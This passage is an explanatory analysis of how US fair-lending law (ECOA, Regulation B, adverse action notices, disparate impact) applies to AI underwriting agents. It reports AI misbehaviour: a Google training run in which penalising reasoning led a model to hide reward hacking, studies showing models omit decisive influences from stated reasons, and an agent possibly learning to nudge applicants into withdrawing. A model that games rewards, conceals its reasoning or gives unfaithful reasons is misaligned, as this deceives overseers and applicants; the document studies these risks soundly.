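The lender could also make a counteroffer. On an income of $3,417, the 40% cap allows about $1,367 a month in total debt payments, which leaves $217 for the new loan. At the same interest rate and term, that would support a loan of roughly $7,600, so the agent might offer her $7,500. The lender must notify her of the offer within 30 days of the completed application. If she accepts, there is no adverse action under ECOA; otherwise, the 90-day rule applies. The lender can avoid tracking that second deadline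 by sending one notice at the start that combines the counteroffer with the reasons for refusing the full amount.

Consumer Compliance Outlook warns lenders not to record counteroffers as approvals. This mistake is easier to make when an AI agent negotiates by chat, because the lender's system may never record a casual "how about $7,500?" as an offer.

An applicant who expressly withdraws gets no notice. Lenders therefore have a reason to monitor their agents, because an agent rewarded for keeping the number of declines down may learn to persuade applicants it might otherwise decline to withdraw.

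In the original version of the story, the agent declines her after reading the tax return, and the lender has 30 days to send the notice. The commentary requires a lender to disclose any factor that triggers an automatic denial, such as bankruptcy or a bad history with the same lender. A fixed debt-to-income cap works in much the same way, so the letter should include the ratio. It should also include "irregular income" if the uneven deposits were a principal reason for the refusal, but not if they only prompted the request for the return, though the agent could write a convincing letter either way.

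More than one company may have this duty. Regulation B defines a creditor as anyone who regularly participates in credit decisions in the ordinary course of business, including by setting the terms of the credit. A company that runs an underwriting agent for a partner bank may therefore be a creditor too. The vendor of the underlying language model presumably isn't one.

### Records the lender must keep

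A lender must keep its records of an application for 25 months after notifying the applicant of its decision or that the application is incomplete. For a withdrawn application, the period runs from the date of application. The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* covers the application, the notice, the reasons, any written complaint of discrimination from the applicant and "any other written or recorded information used in evaluating the application". For an agent, that presumably includes the documents it read, the results its tools returned and its messages with the applicant. It probably also includes the text the language model produced between steps, since the program feeds that text into the next step.

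A narrower comment about computerized decisions lets a lender keep only the items entered from a written application, if it decides mechanically using just those items. That would cover a scorecard but not an agent that looks for other evidence. Under another comment, lenders don't have to keep paper copies if their computers can regenerate all the pertinent information promptly. Stored logs would meet that condition, but running the agent again wouldn't, because the second run might go differently. The rule also doesn't mention the model's version or the instructions it received, although an examiner would need both to reconstruct the decision.

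The lender may keep information it didn't specifically request, such as the photographer's church payments, but may use it to evaluate her only where Regulation B permits.

### Is an agent a scoring system or a judgmental one?

Regulation B classes every method of evaluating applicants as either an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound, credit scoring system" or a "judgmental system". The second category covers everything else, including a loan officer's review of a paper file and a badly built scorecard. BankersOnline, a compliance site, points out that lenders may lawfully automate decisions with a system that doesn't qualify as statistically sound.

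A credit scoring system evaluates applicants "mechanically", based on key attributes of the applicant and aspects of the transaction. To count as sound, it must meet four conditions:

- Its data come from comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied within a reasonable recent period.
- Its developer built it to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests.
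- Its developer used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
- The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when it stops predicting well.

Under the text of the regulation, an agent's own decisions are judgmental. An ordinary underwriting agent fails the first condition because a language model learns mostly from general text, not from a sample of past borrowers. It also has trouble meeting the second, because the vendor built the model for general use. And a system that chooses its own steps is hard to call mechanical. A lender could get closer to meeting the conditions by training the model on its own past loans, fixing the steps in advance and testing the decisions against repayment. But it would then have built something very like a scoring model and lost most of the advantages of an agent.

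The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires a lender using a judgmental system to give reasons that relate to factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". That wording probably covers AI agents, though it fits them awkwardly because an agent isn't a person. Regulation B defines "person" to include corporations, which makes the lender the person, and what its agent reviewed on its behalf is what the lender reviewed. Even if a court rejected that reading, the general comment about factors "considered or scored by a creditor" applies to both judgmental and credit scoring systems.

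A bigger problem is that the commentary suggests methods for finding the principal reasons only for scoring systems. One method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose those people averaged 38 points for time at their bank and 25 for payment history. An applicant who got 20 and 22 fell short by 18 and 3, so time at the bank is the main reason for her denial. The other method compares her points with the average for all applicants instead. The commentary suggests no method for judgmental systems, presumably because its drafters assumed that a loan officer would know why she had turned someone down. An agent's decision has no points to compare, and it is an open question whether an agent can report its own reasons accurately.

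Nor does the word "reviewed" narrow things down, since the language model received the church payments along with the rest of the file.

Lenders often combine scoring with judgment, and the commentary specifies which part the reasons for a denial must come from. If the applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. If she passes and the lender then declines her on judgment, the reasons must come from the judgmental part, even if the scoring model considered some of the same factors. If her score falls in a "gray band" that leads to neither approval nor denial, and the lender declines her after a further review, the reasons must come from both parts.

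The photographer passed the scoring stage because her 6% probability of default was below the 8% cut-off, so her letter shouldn't cite the scoring model's factors. An agent drafting the letter could easily get this wrong, because many scoring models return a list of reasons along with the score, and the agent may copy them. The letter might then give high credit card balances as the reason she was turned down, which would be specific and plausible but false.

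The reasons for a refusal are harder to identify if the agent doesn't treat the cut-off as final. It might accept a score of 6% for someone with a salary but consider it too risky for someone with uneven deposits. The score would then have helped cause the refusal, as if it fell in a gray band that the lender never defined, and the reasons should come from both the score and the agent's assessment. A lender can avoid this by having ordinary software apply the cut-off and not showing the agent the score.

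The classification also determines how the lender may use age. A statistically sound scoring system may use age to predict default, as long as it treats applicants aged 62 or over at least as favourably as younger ones. In a judgmental system, the lender may not base its decision on age or on information related exclusively to age. It may consider age only to assess something else about the individual's creditworthiness, such as whether an applicant close to retirement will have enough income until the end of the loan. When a lender combines the two systems, only the scoring part may use age directly.

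So the photographer's lender could let its scoring model use her date of birth but could not let its agent weigh it directly, even if the agent passes the date to the model. The lender can easily hide the date from the agent, but the agent may still be able to infer her age from pension deposits on a bank statement or a graduation year on a CV. The scoring model could also lose the status that lets it use age directly if the agent feeds it figures that rest on the agent's own judgement. A model that predicts well from the income applicants state may predict less well from the income an agent has worked out, and if it no longer passes validation, the lender can't use age directly in it either.

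### What the CFPB has said about complex algorithms

In a 2020 blog post, *Innovation spotlight*, the CFPB said the existing rules had "built-in flexibility": lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, and they need not stick to the reasons on the sample forms. The commentary's example methods for selecting reasons dated from 1982, and one question the agency wanted to explore was how accurate newer methods were for deep learning and other complex models. It encouraged lenders to try new approaches under its innovation policies, two of which offered a legal safe harbour.

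The agency took a firmer line in May 2022 with Circular 2022-03. It wrote that lenders had the same duty to give accurate reasons whatever technology they used, and could not excuse a failure by calling the technology "too complicated or opaque to understand" (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). The CFPB later added a banner to the 2020 post that described the post as "incomplete". According to the banner, ECOA and Regulation B do not let lenders use technology for which they can't provide accurate reasons.

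The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), first issued in September 2023, covers the sample forms, which include a checklist of common reasons. A lender that just ticks the closest box may still break the law. In the text that Compliance Alliance reproduces, the agency says a broad or vague reason is illegal if it leaves the applicant not knowing what specifically led to the refusal. By that logic, "insufficient income" wouldn't be good enough for the photographer if her freelance work was what counted against her.

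Neither circular is in force, because the CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In the Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau's acting leadership explained that it would issue guidance only where necessary and where it reduced compliance burdens, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that it saw no strong reason for anyone to have relied on non-binding documents. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but said it would not prioritise enforcement against companies that did not follow the guidance in the meantime.

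NCLC (2025) argues that withdrawing the circulars changed very little in law. The statute, the regulation and the official commentary are unchanged, and a court can still find a withdrawn circular's reasoning persuasive. The NCLC writes for lawyers who sue lenders, so it has an interest in this reading, but it seems right about the circulars on algorithms. According to the notice, the agency's past guidance often departed from the statutes, but those circulars are not among the examples given.

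The 2026 amendments to Regulation B also left the notice rules unchanged; the summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists no changes to them. The 2020 blog post is still in the agency's online archive, with a banner referring readers to a circular the agency has withdrawn.

### Is "too complex to explain" ever a defence?

ECOA and Regulation B apply to "all methods of credit evaluation", and the duty to give specific reasons has no exception for methods that the lender doesn't understand. Such an exception would give the lightest duties to the lenders that knew least about their own systems, which would defeat Congress's purpose in 1976.

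Some of the industry accepted this at the time. In CU Times' *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning* (2022), Elizabeth Sullivan of the Credit Union National Association said that Circular 2022-03 contained no new interpretation of Regulation B. That is a useful concession from a trade group, although it had little effect on her members because, she added, few credit unions relied exclusively on such algorithms.

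FedFin's *How Adverse Is This?* (2022), from a financial policy consultancy, criticized the circular as a "sweeping rule" that the agency had issued without public comment. It also objected that lenders would be responsible for thorough notices even when a third party did the underwriting. The lack of public comment is a fair complaint if the circular created a new duty, but the regulation and its commentary already required lenders to give accurate reasons. Withdrawing the circular didn't remove that requirement.

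Lenders have a better argument based on the flexibility that the 2020 post described. If they only have to name the factors, and not explain how they interacted, a complicated model can comply. This argument works reasonably well for a scoring model with a known list of inputs. But the post limited the point to models "where the variables and key reasons are known", and an agent that has read six months of bank statements may not meet that condition.

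Regulation B excuses an "inadvertent error" in a notice, which is a mechanical, electronic or clerical error that the lender can show was unintentional and happened despite procedures reasonably adapted to avoid it. A lender that tests its agent's letters against its decisions might be able to rely on this exception when one letter is wrong. The exception would be much harder to use for a lender that had never checked the letters' accuracy, because it would have no such procedures to point to.

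ECOA also protects lenders that rely in good faith on an official interpretation, which the CFPB issues through the commentary. Neither the 2020 blog post nor the 2025 withdrawal notice is part of the commentary, so a lender that took either as permission not to give applicants the reasons would have a weak defense in court. The lender might still face little risk from the CFPB, given the agency's enforcement priorities. But other federal regulators and the states have their own enforcement powers, and applicants can sue under ECOA.

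A lender therefore can't use complexity to justify giving no reasons or made-up ones. It is much less clear how a lender could prove that an agent's stated reasons are accurate. The commentary still suggests only the two methods from 1982, and both require a score.

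## Whether an agent's stated reasons are its real reasons

A lender that uses a scorecard gets the reasons for a refusal from the same points it added up to make the decision. The commentary on Regulation B suggests two comparisons for finding those reasons, and the table below applies both to an invented applicant who scored 115 points against a pass mark of 150. In each comparison, the leading reason is the factor on which she fell furthest short.

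| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at bank | 20 | 35 | 15 | 37 | 17 |
| Payment history | 40 | 48 | 8 | 65 | 25 |
| Card balances | 25 | 32 | 7 | 38 | 13 |
| Recent credit applications | 30 | 37 | 7 | 35 | 5 |
| Total | 115 | 152 | 37 | 175 | 60 |

The applicant's main problem is her short time at her bank when she is compared with people who barely passed, but her payment history when she is compared with all applicants. Two lenders with the same scorecard could therefore send her letters that give different reasons, and both would be accurate. In each comparison, her shortfalls on the individual answers add up exactly to the gap in total score, because a scorecard assigns the same points to an answer for every applicant.

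### Shapley values and the choice of reference applicant

In a machine-learning model, the effect of one fact can depend on the others, so there are no fixed points to subtract. Lenders commonly use Shapley values instead. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them to divide a team's winnings among its members, and in credit they divide the difference between two people's scores among the factors on which they differ. The calculation starts with a reference applicant who passed, replaces that person's facts with the rejected applicant's one at a time, and records how much each replacement changes the score. The amount depends on the order of the replacements, so the method averages over every possible order. For factor j out of n factors, the formula is:

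φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of factors that doesn't include j, |S| is the number of factors in it, and the sum runs over all such sets. The term v(S) is the model's score for a hypothetical applicant who has the rejected applicant's values for the factors in S and the reference applicant's values for the rest. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before j.

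Suppose a model estimates a 15% chance of default for an applicant with a high card balance and no savings, and the lender's cut-off is 8%. The model's estimate for a reference applicant with a low balance and some savings is 4%, so there are 11 percentage points to explain. The model gives 5% for a high balance with savings and 7% for a low balance without savings. Starting from the reference applicant, raising the balance first adds 1 point, and then removing the savings adds 10. In the opposite order, removing the savings adds 3 points and raising the balance adds 8. The averages are 6.5 points for the lack of savings and 4.5 for the balance, so the lack of savings is the leading reason.

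The lender could have compared the same applicant with a different reference person, using the same model. A person with a low card balance and no savings passes, at 7%. The applicant has no savings either, so her higher balance accounts for the whole 8-point gap between them. A person with a high balance and some savings also passes, at 5%, and in that comparison the applicant's lack of savings accounts for the whole gap.

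*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) applied the method to credit refusals and discussed how to choose a comparison point among accepted applicants. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much this choice affects the reasons given. They simulated credit bureau records, declined the riskiest 20%, and compared each rejected applicant they studied with 50 people who had narrowly passed. Using the 50 with the most similar records instead of a random 50 changed the leading reason for 32% of the applicants studied.

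One of Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated applicants had an account more than 90 days past due and was using 53% of her credit limit. When she was compared with the random group, her late payments explained the whole gap and her card use explained none of it. But everyone in the similar group had also paid late at some point, and they used only 27% of their limits on average, so card use became the leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large. They also found that replacing their fitted model with the true risk formula changed the leading reason for only about 7% of applicants, so the choice of reference group affected the reasons much more than errors in the model did.

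Shapley values therefore don't produce a single correct list of reasons, but anyone can recalculate a lender's list once the lender has stated its reference group.

### Why these methods don't carry over to an agent

To calculate Shapley values, a lender needs a fixed list of factors and a score for every mixture of two applicants' facts, and an underwriting agent provides neither. The photographer's file is mostly text, so someone would have to decide whether six months of deposits count as one factor, six, or several hundred. The list also depends on what the agent does. If the lender replaced her uneven deposits with another applicant's steady ones, the agent might never ask for the tax return, and the income figure that led to her refusal would never enter the file.

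The agent can also approve a file on one run and refuse the same file on another, so each mixture has a refusal rate instead of a score. Just ten factors give 1,024 mixtures, so estimating each rate from 100 runs would take 102,400 runs for one applicant and one reference.

Information that isn't about the applicant may influence an agent's decision. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) gave language models past cases without saying how those cases had ended. A DeepSeek model approved requests 23.8 percentage points less often after reading cases that the policy favoured than after reading cases that it didn't, the opposite of what a designer would probably expect. Six Claude and GPT models showed an effect in the same direction. With a second set of cases, the DeepSeek result was too uncertain to confirm. If an agent looked up old loan files in this way, a letter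 that listed only the applicant's own circumstances would omit that influence.

If the lender asks the agent why it declined a loan, the same language model generates the answer from the file and the decision. Nothing in that process ensures that the explanation matches the computation that produced the decision. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues on these grounds that self-explanations are "outputs like any other" and have no special authority. That is a good reason not to take them on trust, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. A model that has learned how credit decisions usually work might describe its own decisions fairly well, and researchers can test whether it does.

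### Experiments on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. An agent's reasoning at one step becomes input to the next, so a lender might trust that reasoning more than a letter drafted after the decision.

A training run that Google described in October 2026 gives cause for caution about a model's stated reasons. Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high mark without doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty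 no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant. The accompanying post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

This was a small run that didn't feed into any product and had nothing to do with credit, but a lender could easily make a similar mistake. If it penalised its agent in training for any mention of church payments or transfers abroad, the agent might stop mentioning them in its reasoning while they still affected its decisions. The logs would then be less useful as evidence, even though they would look cleaner.

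Models also leave out influences without any such penalty. In a common experiment, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which the rate at which reasoning models mentioned hints they had relied on was often below 20%. The method dates from 2023, when Turpin and colleagues showed that hidden patterns in the example questions swayed models' answers, though the models' explanations never mentioned those patterns.

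Models that reason before answering seem to be more faithful about their reasons than those that don't. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, though it used only one kind of hint. A model may also be more likely to mention an applicant's income than a hint, which is an odd thing to find in a question. These experiments show that written reasoning can omit a decisive influence, but they don't show how often that would happen in underwriting.

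### Experiments on stated reasons

The experiment closest to an adverse action notice comes from staff at the bank BNY. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) gave language models 100 invented client profiles, each with 18 facts such as age, income and financial goals. The models had to match each client with one of 13 financial advisers and name the three facts that had most influenced the choice. The researchers then changed one fact at a time to a very different value, asked again three times, and counted how often the recommended adviser changed. They tested eight configurations of Claude, GPT and Gemini models, four of which were GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort.

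The stated reasons were informative but unreliable. Changing the fact a model had ranked most important changed its recommendation 73% of the time on average, but changing the most influential fact it hadn't named did so 70% of the time. In 57.6% of cases, at least one unnamed fact had more influence than the least influential of the three named ones. This comparison makes the stated reasons look somewhat less reliable than they are, because with 15 unnamed facts and only three trials for each, one will sometimes appear more influential by chance.

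Pawar and colleagues also kept one fact, blanked out the other 17 and checked whether the model still recommended the same adviser. By this measure, GPT-5.4 left a more influential fact out of its three reasons in 76% of cases without reasoning and in 40% at the highest reasoning effort. Its ranking of those reasons didn't improve as consistently.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion by testing whether explanations help to predict what a model will do. Other language models tried to predict the model's answers to similar questions, with and without seeing its explanation. The explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is compatible with the BNY results, since an explanation can be a useful guide to a model's general behaviour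 and still leave out what mattered most in the individual case that an adverse action notice has to explain correctly.

The credit studies mostly test whether a language model can explain another model's decision rather than its own. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* found that when language models had to work out for themselves which factors lay behind a credit model's output, their rankings of those factors generally agreed poorly with the calculated rankings. This matters for an agent that receives only a number from its scoring model and has to explain it.

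Earlier studies used similar methods. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had models edit an input, such as a CV, to reverse their answer, then tested the edited version in a fresh session. Faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared the concepts that most affected three models' answers with those in their explanations, and found patterns of plausible but unfaithful explanations.

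### Testing the photographer's letter

A lender can run a test of this kind on its own agent. Suppose the photographer's letter gives "insufficient income" as the reason. Her debt payments with the new loan come to $1,575 a month, so she needs an income of $3,937.50 a month, or $47,250 a year, to meet the 40% cap. The lender changes the profit on her tax return from $41,000 to $48,000, changes nothing else and runs the file 100 times.

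Suppose the agent approves her in 90 of those 100 runs. To judge whether this supports the letter, the lender also has to run the original file 100 times, because the agent doesn't always ask for the tax return. If it approves her in 30 of those runs, the correction has reduced refusals from 70% to 10%, a drop of 60 percentage points with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Income clearly affects the decision, but the ten remaining refusals suggest that something else is sometimes enough to cause a refusal.

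The size of the correction matters too. If the lender had raised her profit to $60,000, it would have matched her total deposits, implying she had no business expenses. An agent might treat that as a sign of fraud and decline her for a new reason. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that even removing a comma can change a model's output, and that explanations can also vary when the input stays the same. The lender should therefore also run a version with a harmless change, such as a differently formatted date, to see how much the results vary without a meaningful change.

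The test can give the wrong answer when there is more than one reason. Suppose the agent would have declined her for either low income or uneven deposits alone. Correcting her income would then change nothing, and the lender might wrongly conclude that the letter was false. If the agent instead declined her only because of the combination, correcting either one would reverse the decision, and the test couldn't show which was the main reason. Blanking out everything except one factor, as Pawar and colleagues did, gives some extra information, but in their adviser task the two methods often ranked the named facts differently.

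*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) examines refusals that have several reasons, each sufficient on its own. In the study, 20 language models explained refusals under seven sets of fixed rules, three of which covered US food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family was ineligible for public housing both because it exceeded the asset limit and because it owned a suitable home. The explanation mentioned only the assets, so if the family had reduced them and reapplied, the agency would have refused it again because of the home. When a refusal had several reasons and the explanation fully stated at least one, 37% of explanations would have left the applicant in this position.

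The strongest models did much better, giving people enough information to reverse the refusal in 92% to 99% of such cases. Their average fell to 84% when there were four or more independent reasons. Asking the models for every reason helped the weaker ones considerably. But Arunkumar V points out that a letter that stops at four reasons, as the commentary on Regulation B suggests, can still leave the applicant without a way to qualify.

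Another limitation is that rerunning the file from the start measures how the agent usually treats it, while the letter has to explain the one run that led to the refusal. The lender can get closer to explaining that run by loading the saved log up to the point where the tax return arrived, changing the profit, and rerunning only the remaining steps. This tests the final decision but not why the agent asked for the return. To find out what prompted the request, the lender would have to rerun the agent from the bank statements onward with, for example, the transfers abroad removed, and count how often it still asks.

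The lender can test a cited policy in the same way. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes an audit of legal reasoning that holds the facts of a case fixed, swaps the legal authority and checks whether the verdict changes. The lender could raise the cap in the agent's instructions from 40% to 50%, so that the photographer's ratio of 46% passes. If the agent still declined her as often as before, the cap probably wasn't the real reason.

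None of these tests would reveal that the agent had chosen between two defensible income figures.

### Human underwriters also rationalise

A lender could reply that people are no better at stating their real reasons. BankersOnline's *Action Audit* says that loan officers sometimes "know" that a borrower isn't creditworthy and have to think harder to work out why. A clerk may also be given the job of choosing the reason, and has trouble knowing what the officer was thinking unless the officer wrote it down. Lenders have sent letters with reasons chosen this way for decades, and it would be odd to require perfectly accurate reasons only from software.

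Comparing the agent with a loan officer is fair, and in one respect the comparison favours the agent. A lender can test an agent by showing it the same file 100 times with different incomes. The same test wouldn't work on a loan officer, because she would remember the file. The lender therefore has less excuse for not knowing whether the agent's letters are accurate. The comparison doesn't lower the legal standard, which requires accurate reasons from both. If a loan officer made up a reason afterwards, her letter was inaccurate too, but the applicant had little chance of proving it.

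### Letting a fixed model supply the reasons

Lenders can avoid much of the problem by having a scoring model and written rules make the decision and using the language model, at most, to put the reasons into words. Many researchers favour this approach, and Arunkumar V recommends building explanations from the decision rules. When he gave three of the smaller models the complete list of reasons, on average 95% of their explanations contained what the person needed to reverse the refusal.

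The language model can still misstate the reasons it is given. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) had language models turn Shapley values into prose. On German Credit, a public dataset of loan applicants, Mistral Large was right about the applicants' details 90% of the time, about whether a factor had helped or hurt the applicant 81% of the time, and about the factors' order of importance 72% of the time. Many of the mistakes about whether a factor helped or hurt involved facts that sound bad but had counted in the applicant's favour in this dataset, such as having no checking account. The language models seem to have relied on general ideas about credit instead of the Shapley values they were given. A mistake like this in a letter would give the applicant a false reason.

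According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, lenders that use language models to write these notices try to limit errors by supplying only a few top-ranked factors, forbidding invented numbers and switching off random word selection. A simpler solution is to have ordinary software print a prewritten sentence for each reason. The result would be dull, but the notice only has to name the factors, so a language model would add little.

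In this design, the fixed model can't use a letter explaining a missed payment unless someone has turned the letter into a field, even though reading such letters is one of the main reasons to use an agent. The reasons also cover only the part of the process that the fixed model handles. If an agent fills in the income field, the lender still needs either a rule for which figure to use or a record of where each figure came from. But this is the only approach that lets the lender derive the reasons for the final decision from the decision itself.

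### What would settle the question

The experiments above tested single decisions, often on invented inputs, and none ran a full underwriting agent on loan files. A more convincing study would do so, letting the agent choose its own steps and running each file many times. It would compare the reasons in the agent's letters with the effect of changing both the facts the agent cited and those it didn't. It would also have to use current models and repeat the tests when vendors replace them.

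Even then, researchers would be comparing explanations with behaviour, because they can't see the true reasons directly. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that no gold-standard measure of faithfulness exists without a known true answer. A researcher could create one by training an agent to decline applicants for a specific hidden reason, such as working for a particular employer, and then checking whether its letters mention the employer and whether the rerun test detects it. Lenders shouldn't rely on the test to find an agent's real reasons if it misses planted ones.

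Evidence from inside the model would help too. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate a model's internal computation into words as the model writes, then train a classifier on the result to detect unfaithful reasoning. Their method needs access to the model's internals, which a lender renting a closed model from a vendor usually doesn't have.

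Even with better measurements, regulators would have to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose a lender showed that correcting the stated reason reversed 85% of its agent's refusals, and that changing any unstated factor reversed far fewer. That would probably be better evidence than any lender has about its loan officers, but neither Regulation B nor its commentary specifies whether it would be enough.

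## Which forms of lending discrimination are still unlawful

Lenders can discriminate unlawfully through disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic or a stand-in for one. Disparate impact means applying a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the lender intended. Regulation B covered both from 1977 until July 2026, and now covers only disparate treatment. Disparate impact is still unlawful in home lending and under some states' laws, and plaintiffs in two lawsuits are trying to restore it to the regulation.

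### Disparate treatment and stand-ins

ECOA covers "any aspect of a credit transaction", not just the final decision. Suppose two photographers have the same uneven deposits, and the agent accepts the average from one but asks the other for a tax return because of her religion. That is disparate treatment even if both get their loans.

A proxy is a fact that looks neutral but correlates with a protected characteristic, as transfers to relatives abroad do with national origin. Under the new official comment in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), neutral criteria are unlawful only if they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of" helping or hurting people with a protected characteristic.

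Suppose a manager instructs the agent to be stricter with applicants who send money abroad. The instruction is illegal if he wants fewer immigrant customers, but Regulation B allows it if he thinks people who support relatives have less left over for loan payments, even if nearly everyone it hurts is an immigrant. Because the instruction and the results are the same in both cases, a plaintiff needs evidence of the manager's motive, which managers rarely write down.

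It is unclear how far statistics can fill that gap. Industry commenters asked the CFPB to declare that a statistical imbalance alone can't prove disparate treatment. The agency declined and left the question to the courts.

### The three-step test for disparate impact

The idea of disparate impact comes from employment law. The power company in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) required a high school diploma and aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers far more often than white workers, and the company could not show that they were significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court held them unlawful without finding that the company had meant to discriminate.

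Courts usually apply the doctrine in three steps. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The defendant must then show that the practice serves a legitimate business need. If the defendant does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would meet the need with a smaller disparity.

In a hypothetical example, the photographer's lender uses an agent that treats transfers abroad as a sign of complicated finances. The agent therefore asks half of the self-employed applicants of foreign origin for a tax return, but only a fifth of other self-employed applicants. Half of those asked in each group fail the 40% debt-to-income cap, and everyone else passes. As a result, the lender declines 25% of the applicants of foreign origin and 10% of the rest.

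The challenged practice, asking for a tax return because of foreign transfers, accounts for the whole 15-point gap. The lender would answer that it has to verify income, which is a legitimate need but doesn't obviously justify this trigger, since a transfer abroad is weak evidence of whether someone's income is stable. A plaintiff could propose that the agent instead ask everyone whose monthly deposits vary by more than a set amount. If 30% of each group met that test and half of them failed the cap, the lender would decline 15% of both groups. The lender could still object that the new trigger catches fewer bad loans, and the case might depend on its repayment data.

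The cap itself would be much easier to defend, because people whose debts take up half their income are plausibly worse risks. It may well exclude some groups more than others, but disparate impact rules never required lenders to approve every group at the same rate. The old commentary on Regulation B used a similar example, a minimum income for an overdraft line, and said it was probably lawful if income had a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness.

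### How the effects test left Regulation B

Regulation B called the disparate impact doctrine the "effects test". The Federal Reserve, which wrote the regulation at the time, added the test in a 1977 footnote, relying on a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". In 1994 the Justice Department and the main financial regulators jointly confirmed that ECOA covered disparate impact.

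On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of rules that impose such liability, the ABA Banking Journal reports. On November 13, 2025, the CFPB proposed to remove the effects test from Regulation B. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and published the final rule unchanged on April 22, 2026, effective July 21.

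In July 2025, the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces ECOA against many non-bank lenders, has also stopped enforcing such claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

### The CFPB's argument and its critics

The CFPB bases its case on ECOA's wording. When the Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under other laws, it has looked for language about an action's results. The main employment discrimination law forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA only makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of a protected characteristic, which the CFPB reads as a ban on intentional discrimination alone.

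NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that the phrase "on the basis of" in ECOA supports disparate impact claims. The Supreme Court used that phrase to describe disparate impact in *Griggs*, and Congress wrote ECOA a few years later with *Griggs* in mind. The CFPB replies that *Griggs* also used "because of" without any apparent difference in meaning. This reply seems fair, because a phrase that fits disparate treatment and disparate impact equally well can't establish which one Congress meant.

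Critics have a better argument based on the Fair Housing Act. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under two sections of that law. One of them covers home loans and is worded much like ECOA. It forbids lenders to "discriminate against any person" because of race and other characteristics, and it does not mention effects.

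The CFPB answers that the home loan section is accompanied by provisions that ECOA lacks. The section before it contains the language about effects. The home loan section also has an exemption that lets appraisers consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if the law banned only intentional discrimination. ECOA's exemptions, such as the one that lets a sound scoring system use age, only excuse what would otherwise be disparate treatment. This difference is real but may not be decisive, because the Court also said that it had read similar wording in another statute to cover disparate impact.

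Critics also point to ECOA's punitive damages section, which requires courts to consider how far a lender's violation was "intentional". This implies that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replies that there are degrees of intent. It could have given the simpler answer that ECOA imposes duties besides the ban on discrimination, such as sending notices, and a lender can easily breach those by accident.

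The Senate report is harder for the CFPB to dismiss. By the CFPB's own account, Congress re-enacted all of ECOA in 1976, so the report accompanied the text now in force. That answers the objection from some of the rule's supporters that the report came two years after Congress wrote the ban on discrimination in 1974. The CFPB mainly responds that a committee report can't override a statute, and the current Supreme Court would probably agree.

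Each side claims some support from the lower courts. NCLC describes 50 years of consistent interpretation. The CFPB counts two federal appeals courts that assumed ECOA covers disparate impact without deciding the question, and two that accepted it with little discussion. The Supreme Court later vacated one of the latter two decisions on other grounds. ECOA has less precedent on this question than the Fair Housing Act, which all nine appeals courts to consider the issue had agreed covers disparate impact before Congress amended it.

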